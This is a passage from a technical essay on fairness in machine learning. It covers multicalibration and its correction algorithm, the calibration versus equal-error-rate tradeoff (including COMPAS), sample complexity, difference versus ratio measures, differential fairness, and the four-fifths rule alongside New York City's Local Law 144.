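|---|---|---|---|
| Within the group, size floor of 5% | 0.01 | no limit | no limit |
| Square root of group size | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Weighted by group size | 0.04 | 0.25 | no limit |

Both older forms remain in use. For example, *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* (2026) bounds an error divided by the group's size. Another variant, proportional multicalibration, replaces the difference with a ratio.

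Size weighting helps when nobody recorded who belongs to which group. Suppose an auditor guesses membership from other data and gets it wrong for 2% of the population. Each wrong guess adds or removes one person, whose score is off by at most 1, so the size-weighted error changes by at most 0.02. Bharti and colleagues prove this for multiaccuracy and multicalibration, with a tighter bound for very accurate scores. No such guarantee exists for the error inside a group that makes up 1% of the population, because the wrong guesses could outnumber the group.

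The drawback is that many small groups can have large errors at once. Dwork and colleagues construct an example on a grid of applicants. A version with 100 rows and 100 columns has 10,000 applicants. Everyone in row k has a score of k/100, and the first k people in the row repay. The family has 100 groups, each made up of the applicants in one row who repay. No group's size-weighted error exceeds 0.0025, so the score passes even under a strict tolerance. Yet the groups together contain all 5,050 applicants who repay, and their average score is only 0.67.

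Dwork and colleagues therefore propose strict multicalibration, which takes the worst group's error at each score level and averages these errors over the levels. On their grid, the strict error stays near 1/3 however fine the grid becomes. They consider it clearly undesirable for a fairness certificate to allow a different group to be wronged at every score level.

### The correction algorithm

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that a multicalibrated score exists for any family of sufficiently large groups, and they gave a method for computing one:

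1. Give everyone a score of 1/2, or start from an existing score.
2. Divide the range of scores into intervals of width λ.
3. Search for a group and an interval in which the average label differs from the average score by more than α. Skip intervals that contain less than a fraction αλ of the group.
4. Add the difference to the score of every group member in that interval, and cut off any result below 0 or above 1.
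5. Return to step 3 until the search finds nothing, then give everyone in the same interval the interval's average score.

For multiaccuracy, the method needs no intervals and shifts the scores of a whole group at a time.

Suppose we run the method for two rounds on the 400 loan applicants, with a tolerance of 0.05 and each distinct score treated as its own interval. In round 1, the search finds the women with a score of 0.4. Since 60% of them repay, the method raises their score by 0.2. All 200 women now have a score of 0.6, but only half of them repay, so in round 2 the method lowers all their scores by 0.1.

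| | Women, first row | Women, second row | Men, first row | Men, second row | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share repaying | 60% | 40% | 20% | 80% | |
| Starting score | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.240 |
| After round 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.230 |
| After round 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.225 |

Two more rounds move the men's scores to 0.2 and 0.8, after which the search finds nothing. The score is now multicalibrated, but it no longer distinguishes between the two kinds of women. If the method had started with 1/2 for everyone, it would have stopped immediately, because half of the women and half of the men repay. Multicalibration protects the more creditworthy women only if the family contains a group that separates them from the other women. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues make the same point about calibration for a few broad groups, which a lender can satisfy by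 giving every member the group's average.

It is not obvious that the method ever stops. Groups overlap, so correcting the score for women can spoil it for people over 60. The proof relies on the mean squared error, the average of (y − s)² over the population, which falls in every round. Suppose the search finds n people whose labels exceed their scores by δ on average. The sum of y − s over these people is nδ, so adding δ to their scores reduces the sum of squared errors by

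Σ(y − s)² − Σ(y − s − δ)² = 2δ × nδ − nδ² = nδ².

The mean squared error therefore falls by these people's share of the population times δ². In round 1 the drop was 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.01, and in round 2 it was 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005.

Every shift exceeds α in size and applies to at least a fraction αλφ of the population, so each round reduces the mean squared error by more than α³λφ. The error starts at 1/4 if everyone's initial score is 1/2, and it cannot fall below zero. The method therefore stops within 1/(4α³λφ) rounds, which is 50,000 rounds when α = λ = 0.1 and φ = 0.05. For multiaccuracy, the limit is 1/(4α²φ), or 500 rounds with the same values. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues allow for averages estimated from a sample, which changes only the constant.

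These limits do not depend on the number of groups, but each round has to search the whole family, and for rich families this search is as hard as agnostic learning.

Multicalibration barely reduces accuracy because, by the same calculation, each correction moves the score closer to the labels. An auditor can therefore apply the method to a score from any source, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that the score's mean squared error rises by less than 6α even after rounding. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) applies a variant to language models' confidence scores, and the squared error again falls in every round.

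When the method works from a sample, each search depends on the earlier corrections, so reusing the same data can make the score fit chance patterns in the sample. Drawing new data for every round would avoid this but require much more data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead use differential privacy, which adds noise so that no single record has much influence on the result. Their sample size is on the order of log|G| / (α^5.5 × φ^1.5).

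### Why calibration conflicts with equal error rates

Decisions based on a multicalibrated score can still have very different error rates across subgroups. In the rain example of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, the forecasts of 80% for the wet city and 20% for the dry city were both calibrated. Suppose hotels warn their guests of rain whenever the forecast exceeds 50%. Guests in the wet city then get a false warning on every dry day, while guests in the dry city never get one, so the false positive rates are 100% and 0%.

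A forecaster who knows only the city cannot satisfy the mayor without making the forecasts less accurate, because treating dry days alike requires the same average forecast in both cities. Forecasting 50% everywhere would meet this requirement but be off by 30 points in each city, raising the mean squared error from 0.16 to 0.25.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that the conflict is general. They considered three conditions on two groups: calibration in each group, equal average scores across groups for people with label 1, and equal average scores across groups for people with label 0. The last two conditions generalize equal false negative and false positive rates. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same prevalence (the share of members with label 1).

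A short calculation shows why. Let p be a group's prevalence, and let a and b be the average scores of its members with label 0 and label 1. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to p, so

p = (1 − p) × a + p × b, which gives p × (1 − b) = (1 − p) × a.

If b is less than 1, then p/(1 − p) = a/(1 − b). Both groups have the same a and b, so they must have the same prevalence. If b equals 1, then a must be 0, and the score separates the labels perfectly. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a score can nearly satisfy all three conditions only if the groups have nearly equal prevalence or prediction is nearly perfect.

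For yes-or-no decisions, *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) derives a similar result from Bayes' rule. Let PPV be the share of accepted people who have a positive label, and let FPR and FNR be the false positive and false negative rates. Counting the people in each category gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different prevalence, their false positive rates must differ.

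The best-known case is COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of rearrest. *Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) reviews ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, which counted a score of 5 or more as high risk. Among defendants who were not rearrested, 44.9% of those who were black and 23.5% of those who were white had a high-risk score. Yet a given score corresponded to about the same chance of rearrest for both races. The overall rearrest rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. By the formula above, that difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants, even with equal PPV and FNR.

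*Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) concludes that a designer must choose between equal predictive values and equal error rates. But calibrated scores do not require equal predictive values, which leaves a way out. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) asks for calibration of the score and equal error rates only for the decisions that follow from it. With illustrative numbers and a threshold of 0.5:

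| Group | Score | People | Positive label | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 40 | 30 | Accept |
| A | 0.25 | 40 | 10 | Reject |
| B | 0.5 | 30 | 15 | Accept |
| B | 0.1 | 50 | 5 | Reject |

The score is calibrated in both groups, and both have a false positive rate and a false negative rate of 25%, although prevalence is 50% in group A and 25% in group B. This is a counterexample to Long's rule that one threshold on a calibrated score always gives the higher-prevalence group more false positives. The equal error rates are fragile because they depend on how scores are spread in each group, and moving the threshold to 0.6 would reject everyone in group B. Among accepted members, 75% have a positive label in group A, compared with 50% in group B.

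### Which standard is fairer

The main argument for calibration is that a score should mean the same thing for everyone. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if defendants with a score of 8 were more dangerous in one group than in another, a judge would have a reason to treat them differently according to their group.

Long goes further and argues that equal false positive rates in themselves have nothing to do with fairness. In Long's view, fairness requires giving everyone's interests the same weight, which means applying the same risk threshold to everyone. Equalizing the false positive rates for COMPAS would require a judge to detain some white defendants while releasing black defendants with the same estimated risk. Long then imagines a program that gives money to people at high risk of rearrest. Here a false positive benefits the person, and equalizing the rates would require black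 defendants to meet a higher risk threshold to receive money.

Medical cases are clearer because a wrong risk estimate harms the patient. Tay-Sachs disease is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue that a genetic testing company should not lower its risk estimates for Ashkenazi customers to equalize false positives. Multicalibration would still stop the company from relying on ancestry alone, if the family includes groups identifiable from other data. Bharti and colleagues give the example of breast cancer screening, where older women are generally at higher risk. Equalizing false positive rates across ages could lead to missed cancers in older women, and equalizing false negative rates could lead to unnecessary biopsies.

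The argument for equal error rates focuses on the people who get inaccurate scores. Kleinberg and colleagues note that people with label 0 in the higher-scoring group have done nothing to deserve their higher scores. Similarly, if a lender gives everyone in a poor community the same low score, that score may be calibrated for the community, but comparing false negative rates would reveal the harm to its creditworthy members.

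Past discrimination may also have lowered a group's salaries and therefore its ability to repay loans, and an accurate score passes this disadvantage on. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept that preferential treatment may be right in such cases. They cite work by Hardt and colleagues that promotes a form of equal error rates as "corrective discrimination", and suggest that a lender could apply such a correction to a multicalibrated score.

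The case for calibration is stronger than the case for equal error rates when the labels are trustworthy and the aim is to estimate risk. Unequal error rates are then a reason to look for information that the score does not use, for example by requiring multicalibration over a richer family of subgroups. When the aim is to correct an injustice, accuracy is the wrong goal, and the choice of remedy is political. Both standards depend on the labels. COMPAS data record arrests, not crimes, so a score can be calibrated for rearrest and still overstate how often people in heavily policed neighborhoods commit crimes.

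### How much data multicalibration needs

Ordinary calibration takes little data because a learner can give everyone the same score. If that score is the estimated share of positive labels in the population, calibrating it to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² people. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that multicalibration with size-weighted error takes on the order of 1/ε³ people, up to logarithmic factors, and that no learning method can do better in the worst case. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for ordinary calibration. The methods known to reach the 1/ε³ rate assign scores partly at random, so two applicants with identical records can receive different scores.

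The theorem covers families of up to ε^−κ groups, where κ is any fixed positive number. With κ = 2 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 10,000 groups. The upper bound is on the order of log|G| / ε³, so the number of groups has little effect on it. The lower bound requires the family to grow as ε shrinks, but only as fast as a power of log(1/ε). If the number of groups stays fixed, the exponent of 1/ε drops from 3 to 2, because a learner can divide the population into at most 2^|G| cells of people who belong to exactly the same groups and estimate the average label in each cell.

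The proof of the lower bound hides a pattern in the data. It uses m types of people, with m close to 1/ε. The true probability of a positive label rises in steps from one type to the next, and small shifts of about 1/m in these probabilities encode the pattern. The groups are chosen so that a multicalibrated score must be close enough to the true probabilities to reveal every shift. The number of possible patterns is exponential in m, so identifying the right one takes information proportional to m. Because the shifts are so small, each person in the sample supplies only about 1/m² of information. The learner therefore needs on the order of m³ people, or about 1/ε³.

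The paper converts earlier results to the same measure of error. After this conversion, the original algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues needs on the order of 1/ε⁷ samples, and two later methods need 1/ε⁸ and 1/ε¹⁰. These exponents partly reflect the conversion, since the methods were designed for other measures. Randomized methods, including that of Haghtalab and colleagues, reduced the exponent to 4, and an online algorithm from 2025 leads to 3. The best previous lower bound was 1/ε^2.5, which Gibbs and Tibshirani proved in 2025 for deterministic methods. Their bound applies even to calibrated multiaccuracy.

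Predicting more than an average takes more data. Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, study predictions of several linked quantities, such as the mean, variance and skewness of a patient's hospital stay. For k linked quantities, with k at least 2, the required sample size grows as 1/ε^(k+2), or 1/ε⁵ for these three. Predicting the variance alone correctly for every group may be impossible. If one kind of patient always stays one day, another always stays two, and the two kinds are equally common, the variance is zero for each kind but 1/4 for both together, so no single set of variance predictions is right for all three groups.

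All these figures are for learning a score. Auditing a finished score can take less data, depending on how many levels it has. With K levels, a group's multicalibration error is the largest of 2^K signed sums, one for each way of assigning a plus or minus to the levels. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to every sum in every group, shows that a sample of

m ≥ (2/ε²) × (K × ln 2 + ln(|G|/δ))

people estimates the error of every group to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For a score with ten levels, all 59,049 conjunctions of ten attributes, ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence, that is about 418,000 people. With 100 levels it is about 1.67 million. An auditor can save three quarters of the data by rounding the score to ten levels first, but the result then applies only to the rounded score.

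## Differences, ratios and the weight given to group size

The terms "additive" and "multiplicative", applied to a measure of unfairness, can refer to any of three choices. The first is whether to compare two rates by subtracting or dividing. If a classifier accepts 45% of a group and 50% of the population, the conditional gap is 5 percentage points and the ratio is 0.9. The second is whether to multiply the gap by the group's share of the population, which gives the size-weighted gap of Kearns and colleagues. The third is which guarantee to require of the search for the worst subgroup. An additive guarantee means that the certificate's unfairness is within a fixed amount of the worst subgroup's, and a multiplicative guarantee means that it is at least a fixed fraction of the worst subgroup's.

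Differences and ratios are easy to confuse. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) describes the four-fifths rule of U.S. employment law as a threshold of 0.2 on the difference between two rates, but the rule concerns their ratio. An employer who hires 10% of male applicants and no women violates the rule as badly as possible, since the ratio is 0, yet the difference is only 0.1, which is within the 0.2 threshold.

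### Three cases that the measures rank differently

Let p be a group's acceptance rate and b the base rate. Taking b out of the conditional gap gives

Pr[g = 1] × |p − b| = Pr[g = 1] × b × |p/b − 1|.

The last factor is the group's relative deviation from the base rate, which is 0.1 for a group whose rate is 10% below it. The size-weighted gap therefore gives a relative deviation less weight when the group is small, and less still when acceptance is also rare.

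| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 2% | 50% | 50% |
| Group's share of the population | 10% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Group's acceptance rate | 0.5% | 45% | 0% |
| Conditional gap | 1.5 points | 5 points | 50 points |
| Ratio to the base rate | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Size-weighted gap | 0.0015 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| Missing acceptances per 100,000 people | 150 | 500 | 50 |

In case A, for example, the size-weighted gap is 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.75 = 0.0015. From worst to mildest, the cases rank B, A, C by the size-weighted gap; C, B, A by the conditional gap; and C, A, B by the ratio. An auditor who applies a tolerance of 0.002 to the size-weighted gap would object only to case B. An auditor who requires a minimum ratio of 0.8 would object to cases A and C but not B.

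The size-weighted gap in the last row of the table reflects how many acceptances a group is missing relative to the base rate. In a population of 100,000, the group in case B has 10,000 members. At the base rate, 5,000 of them would be accepted, but only 4,500 are, so 500 acceptances are missing. In case C only 50 are missing, but those are all the acceptances the group's 100 members would have received at the base rate.

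These three cases involve different classifiers. Within one classifier, the base rate is the same for every group, so the conditional gap and the relative deviation from the base rate always rank groups in the same order. Ratios can still rank groups differently from differences if the auditor treats halving and doubling as equally bad. With a base rate of 40%, a group at 70% has a larger gap than a group at 20% (30 points against 20), but the first group's rate differs from the base rate by a factor of 1.75 and the second's by a factor of 2. Weighting by group size changes the order much more. With this weighting, a 5-point gap for a group that makes up 20% of the population counts twice as much as a 50-point gap for a group that makes up 1%.

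### Differential fairness

*An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) rejects size weighting because it gives the least weight to minorities, who often suffer the most discrimination. Its example is a classifier that accepts 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. If the minority's population share is m, its size-weighted gap is 0.7 × m × (1 − m). This is 0.175 when the minority is half the population but only 0.007 when it is 1%, although the classifier accepts 10% of its members in both cases.

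Their alternative, differential fairness, compares every pair of groups i and j directly. Each group is a complete combination of the protected attributes, such as one race, one gender and one nationality. A classifier is ε-differentially fair if, for both decisions d,

e^(−ε) ≤ Pr[D = d | group i] / Pr[D = d | group j] ≤ e^ε.

At ε = 0 all groups have equal rates, and at ε = 0.223 every group's rate is at least 80% of any other group's. In the example of the minority and the majority, ε is the natural logarithm of 8, or about 2.08, regardless of the minority's size.

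Foulds and colleagues illustrate the measure with admissions to an imaginary university.

| Admitted | Gender A | Gender B |
|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 81 of 87 (93.1%) | 234 of 270 (86.7%) |
| Race 2 | 192 of 263 (73.0%) | 55 of 80 (68.8%) |

The lowest admission rate is 74% of the highest. The rejection rates differ far more in relative terms, at 31.3% for one group and 6.9% for another. Their ratio of about 4.5 determines ε, which is 1.51. It is 0.87 for race alone and 0.23 for gender alone.

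Dropping an attribute can never raise ε. A broad group's rate is a weighted average of the rates of the combinations inside it, so it lies between the lowest and highest of those rates. The same argument applies to any union of combinations, such as black men and white women together. With ten yes-or-no attributes, an auditor who checks the 1,024 complete combinations has therefore also checked all 59,049 conjunctions, and every halfspace and decision tree on those attributes. The size-weighted gap lacks this property because finer groups get less weight. On the COMPAS data, Foulds and colleagues measured a worst size-weighted gap of 0.066 for gender alone and 0.060 for combinations of race and gender. An auditor who uses this measure therefore has to check the broad groups as well.

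They also trained neural networks with a penalty on ε. On a 1994 U.S. census dataset, the penalty reduced ε from 1.65 to 0.43, while accuracy fell from 83.9% to 81.1%. These ε values come from averages of the predicted probabilities. But when the researchers counted the yes-or-no decisions, ε fell only from 2.12 to 1.60, which means one group still received some outcome about five times as often as another.

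### Worst-to-best ratios, and which outcome to count

A simpler ratio measure divides the lowest rate among all subgroups by the highest. *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan, 2021) applies this ratio to a model that predicts whether law students will pass the bar exam. It compares false negative rates, the share of students who passed but were predicted to fail. The rate is 6.5% for black men and 0.24% for Asian women, which gives a ratio of about 0.04. The ratio is 0.40 for race alone and 0.36 for gender alone, so the disparity is much larger when race and gender are combined.

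But the result depends on what the auditor counts. If 6.5% of successful black men get a wrong prediction, 93.5% get a right one, compared with 99.8% of successful Asian women. The ratio of these shares is 0.94, so the same model on the same data has a very poor ratio for errors and a good one for correct predictions. The poor ratio also rests on very little evidence. A single error among 417 people would produce the 0.2398% error rate for successful Asian women. If so, one error fewer would have made the ratio 0, and one more would have raised it to 0.06.

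Ratios can rank two cases differently depending on whether they compare acceptance rates or rejection rates. In case A, the group's acceptance rate is a quarter of the overall rate, but its rejection rate of 99.5% is only 1.015 times the overall rate of 98%. In case B, the rejection ratio is 1.1, so case B looks worse than case A by rejections, even though case A looks worse by acceptances. Differences avoid this problem because the gap between two rejection rates is the same size as the gap between the corresponding acceptance rates.

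Differential fairness removes the choice of outcome by checking both, so in practice the rarer outcome usually determines ε. It seems better to choose the outcome according to what matters in each case. When a university has few places, applicants care about their chance of getting one, and a group with a quarter of the usual chance has a serious complaint. When a bank approves 98% of its customers' card payments, a group that is refused five times as often also has a complaint, but the disparity would barely show in the ratio of approval rates.

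### Tiny groups and the role of priors

Ratio measures that take the worst case over many small groups can make a fair procedure look unfair. Suppose a lender flips a coin for each applicant, and each of the 1,024 combinations of ten attributes has ten applicants. The chance that a given group gets no loans is 1 in 1,024, so there is a 63% chance that at least one group gets none. The ratio of the lowest approval rate to the highest is then 0, and ε is infinite.

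To keep ε finite, Foulds and colleagues use a Dirichlet prior, which amounts to adding a few imaginary people to every group. If the lender accepts k of a group's n members, the estimated acceptance rate becomes

(k + a) / (n + 2a),

where a is the number of imaginary acceptances and also the number of imaginary rejections. With a = 1, a group with no loans among ten applicants has an estimated rate of 1/12, and a group with ten loans has a rate of 11/12. The ratio between them is still 11, although only luck separates them.

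As the number of attributes grows, groups get smaller and the prior has more influence on their estimated rates. If one group is a single accepted person and another is a single rejected person, the ratio of their estimated acceptance rates is (1 + a)/a. This is 2 for a = 1 and 101 for a = 0.01, so the result depends on the auditor's choice of the prior parameter a. Němeček and colleagues consider differential fairness uninformative with many attributes for this reason. They also avoid ratio measures because their optimization method needs linear constraints.

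*A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) describes another approach, probabilistic fairness, which measures the expected share of the population that faces discrimination above ε instead of requiring every group to satisfy that limit. This solves the problem of empty groups but makes group size matter again, since a classifier can then treat a small enough group arbitrarily badly.

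### Proportional multicalibration

The choice between absolute and relative error also arises for risk scores. The original form of multicalibration lets every score be off by up to the same absolute amount, α. La Cava, Lett and Wan (2022), in *Proportional Multicalibration*, consider a tolerance of 0.05. Among people with a score of 0.9, the true rate of positive labels is at least 0.85, so the score is off by at most about 6% of the true rate. Among people with a score of 0.3, the true rate can be 0.25, an error of 20%. If low scores are often wrong for one group of patients, doctors may learn to distrust the scores for that group.

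Proportional multicalibration makes the tolerance relative. For every group g and score v, let r be the share of group members with score v who have a positive label. The requirement is

|v − r| ≤ α × r.

Under proportional multicalibration, the true rates of two groups with the same score differ by a factor of at most (1 + α)/(1 − α), which is 1.22 for α = 0.1. Ordinary multicalibration with the same α allows true rates of 0.1 and 0.3 at a score of 0.2, a factor of 3. The proportional version also implies the ordinary one with a slightly larger tolerance, α/(1 − α).

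La Cava and colleagues adapt the correction algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, giving low-risk groups a much stricter tolerance. The adapted algorithm skips any combination of group and interval where the rate of positive labels is ρ or less, because a relative error has little meaning when almost nobody has a positive label. The stricter tolerance raises the proven limit on the number of steps by a factor on the order of 1/ρ², which is 10,000 when ρ = 0.01.

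The measured increase in computation was far smaller. La Cava and colleagues predicted hospital admission for 173,561 emergency department visits. Excluding patients of unknown race, admission rates ranged from 10% for Hispanic women to 48% for Native American men. Starting from a random forest, a standard prediction method, the proportional algorithm typically took 172 updates and 80 seconds to reach its best ordinary multicalibration error, compared with 82 updates and 44 seconds for the ordinary algorithm. To reach its best relative error, the proportional algorithm took 188 updates, while the ordinary one took 504 and still ended with a larger error. Overall predictive performance barely changed.

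These results are encouraging for moderately large groups. But the algorithm's guarantee covers only groups that meet a minimum size, which the experiments set at 5% or 10% of patients. Native American patients accounted for 0.25% of the visits, so the guarantee did not cover them.

### Ratios between individuals, and repeated decisions

Individual fairness, which requires similar treatment for similar people, also comes in an additive and a multiplicative form. Both use a distance d(u, v) that measures how much two people, u and v, differ in qualifications. Let p(u) be person u's chance of acceptance. Additive metric fairness requires |p(u) − p(v)| ≤ d(u, v). Multiplicative metric fairness requires p(u) ≤ p(v) × e^d(u, v), and the same inequality with u and v swapped.

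The multiplicative form is scale-invariant, so halving everyone's chance of acceptance leaves all the ratios unchanged. The additive form becomes easier to satisfy as chances shrink. *Multiplicative Metric Fairness Under Composition* (Mossé, 2023) gives the example of two groups of investors, one of which invested a cent more than the other. If the distance between them is 0.01, additive fairness allows an investment scheme to pay one group with a probability of 1% and the other never. The multiplicative form doesn't allow this because no finite factor turns zero into 1%.

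Small differences matter more when many institutions make similar decisions. Suppose 300 universities each accept one applicant with probability 1% and never accept another, similar applicant. Every university satisfies additive fairness with a distance of 0.01. If the decisions are independent, the first applicant has a 95% chance of at least one offer and the second has no chance of any.

Mossé proves that multiplicative fairness limits this kind of accumulation. If each university is fair with respect to its own distance, the chance of at least one offer is fair with respect to the largest of those distances. For example, if the second applicant's chance at each university is 0.5%, that applicant's chance of at least one offer is 78%. The ratio between the two applicants' chances has fallen from 2 to 1.2, although the difference has grown from half a percentage point to 17 points. When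 a person needs several acceptances, such as admission and financial aid, the distances add up, so two committees that each favor the same applicant by a factor of 2 together favor that applicant by a factor of 4.

This result has two limitations. It assumes that decisions are independent, which is unrealistic if all the universities buy the same software. It also applies only to the outcome whose ratio the auditor limits. Limiting the ratio of acceptance probabilities at each stage does not limit the ratio of people's chances of failing at least one required stage. If one person passes each of two stages with probability 99.9% and another with probability 99%, their chances of acceptance are almost equal, but the second person is about ten times as likely to fail at least one stage. Mossé's definition covers only acceptance, whereas the original definition, from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues,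 also covered rejection.

### The four-fifths rule and New York City's Local Law 144

U.S. employment regulation has used a ratio since 1978, when the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines, a group's selection rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Such evidence supports a disparate-impact claim, which alleges that a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. The employer can answer that the practice is job-related and necessary. The guidelines also allow for chance when the numbers are small.

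The rule compares races with each other and sexes with each other. In 1979, in official answers to employers' questions, the agencies said that employers did not have to compare combinations such as black women and white men. They reasoned that a neutral procedure without adverse impact on any race or sex was unlikely to have an adverse impact on a combination. The classifier that accepts exactly the black men and the white women is a counterexample, since its ratios are 1 for race and 1 for sex but 0 for black women.

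The rule's future is now in doubt. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The department argues that the guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race, because they could be liable for unequal outcomes regardless of their likely intent. Former agency leaders replied that the Supreme Court has enforced disparate-impact law for many years without finding that it conflicts with the Constitution. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, they also criticized the opinion for relying heavily on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined.

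The EEOC has proposed to rescind the guidelines. The National Law Review reports that the federal regulatory agenda projected a final rule for November 2026, effective January 2027, and that other agencies could keep applying their own reading. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) stresses that disparate-impact liability would survive because Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. The experts Maurer consulted for *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance 'Gray Area'* (2026) advise employers to keep analyzing adverse impact.

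New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 extends the ratio to combinations of groups. An employer may use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates each category's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by the highest selection rate of any category. For tools that produce scores, the auditor instead uses the share of people in each category who score above the median. The categories include each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two, such as Hispanic women. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply even if the published ratios are low.

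In a New York audit, the auditor may leave out a category that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the summary must justify the omission and still give the number of people in the category and their selection or scoring rate. This size floor works differently from size weighting. With a base rate of 50% and a tolerance of 0.01, no group below 2% can violate the size-weighted criterion. But a group of 3% counts fully in a New York audit, whereas it violates the size-weighted criterion only if its acceptance rate is more than 33 points from the base rate. Researchers sometimes set the floor much lower. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* uses 0.1% of the sample.

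The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller judged the enforcement ineffective. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

### Should small groups count for less?

Kearns and colleagues weight by group size so that one sample size gives reliable estimates for all groups in the family at once. Without the weight, the auditor needs enough people from every group. Estimating one group's acceptance rate to within 5 points with 95% confidence takes up to about 740 members, by Hoeffding's inequality. If the group makes up 0.1% of the population, finding that many members takes a random sample of about 740,000 people. Foulds and colleagues accept this requirement because they have only a few attributes in mind, which typically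 define between 4 and 32 groups.

Size weighting can also be defended on moral grounds. A regulator who can fix only one problem might choose case B, where 500 people per 100,000 miss out, over case C, where 50 do. Foulds and colleagues recognize this as a form of total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare. They do not dismiss it, but they object that a total can look good while particular people fare very badly. The burden of size weighting also falls unevenly. O'Neill and Costello (2026), in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, sorted the people in a census dataset into groups with identical values on every variable. In that dataset, 37% of non-white people belonged to groups of at most 25, compared with 9% of white people.

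The statistical argument does not justify ignoring case C. In a population of 100,000, the group has 100 members. If each had a 50% chance of acceptance, the probability of the classifier rejecting all of them by luck would be less than 1 in 10^30, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the disparity, even after a search through billions of groups. Yet the size-weighted gap of 0.0005 is smaller than almost any tolerance an auditor would choose. Weighting by size is a convenient way to ignore groups with too little data, but it also hides disparities in small groups that have enough.

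Ferrara and colleagues replace the fixed tolerance with a significance test for each group. When a classifier rejects half the population, the test finds discrimination against a group of ten only if at least nine are rejected. When the classifier rejects 90%, a group must have at least 35 members for the test to find discrimination, even if all of them are rejected. A similar calculation gives a minimum of about 180 members at the 98% rejection rate of case A. Although the test adapts to group size, it will detect differences too small to matter in a very large group. At the usual 5% level, it would also wrongly flag about 51 of 1,024 fairly treated groups unless the auditor corrects for the number of tests.

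The square-root weighting that Haghtalab and colleagues proposed for multicalibration is also a compromise here, because random error shrinks with the square root of group size. In *Measuring multi-calibration*, Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) apply this idea by dividing each group's calibration error by its expected random variation. They found that their estimates were mostly noise without this step. In a population of 10,000, the same calculation for acceptance rates puts the group's number of acceptances 3.4 standard deviations below expectation in case A and 3.2 in cases B and C. The evidence of a disparity is therefore about equally strong in all three cases, and the measures differ in how much importance they give each disparity.

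Ratios are most useful when acceptance rates are low, but that is also when estimating them takes the most data. Measuring a 50% acceptance rate to within a fifth of its value, with 95% confidence, takes about 100 group members, but measuring a 2% rate equally well takes about 4,700. Searching a large family for the worst ratio adds to the difficulty. Still, a difference of 1.5 percentage points does not show that the people in case A have a quarter of the usual chance of acceptance. An auditor who has found a suspicious group can avoid choosing a measure by publishing the group's size, its acceptance rate and the base rate, from which readers can calculate all of these measures. During the search, the auditor must choose, because the measure determines which group the search finds.

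## Why finding the worst subgroup is as hard as agnostic learning

To find the subgroup with the largest size-weighted gap, an auditor has to predict the classifier's yes-or-no decisions from people's attributes, using only rules of a simple form. This is a standard machine learning problem, and Kearns and colleagues proved that auditing is equally hard. Both are intractable in the worst case, even for conjunctions and halfspaces. But the equivalence also means that any learning method that works on a particular dataset can audit that dataset.

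### The audit and its two thresholds

Kearns and colleagues define an audit with two thresholds, γ and γ′, where γ′ is at most γ. The auditor draws people at random and sees their protected attributes, their true labels and the classifier's decisions. A group's weighted gap is its conditional gap times its population share. If some group in the family has a weighted gap above γ, the audit must return a certificate, meaning a group whose weighted gap is above γ′. If no group's weighted gap is above γ′, the audit must report that the classifier is fair. When the largest weighted gap lies between the thresholds, either answer is acceptable. The audit may fail with a small probability δ, and it must run in time polynomial in 1/γ′ and log(1/δ).

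Suppose γ = 0.04 and γ′ = 0.01, and the worst group has a gap of 0.05. The auditor can return any group with a gap above 0.01, even if it isn't the worst one. The task gets easier as γ grows and γ′ shrinks, so a proof that auditing is hard is strongest when the two thresholds are far apart.

### Weak agnostic learning

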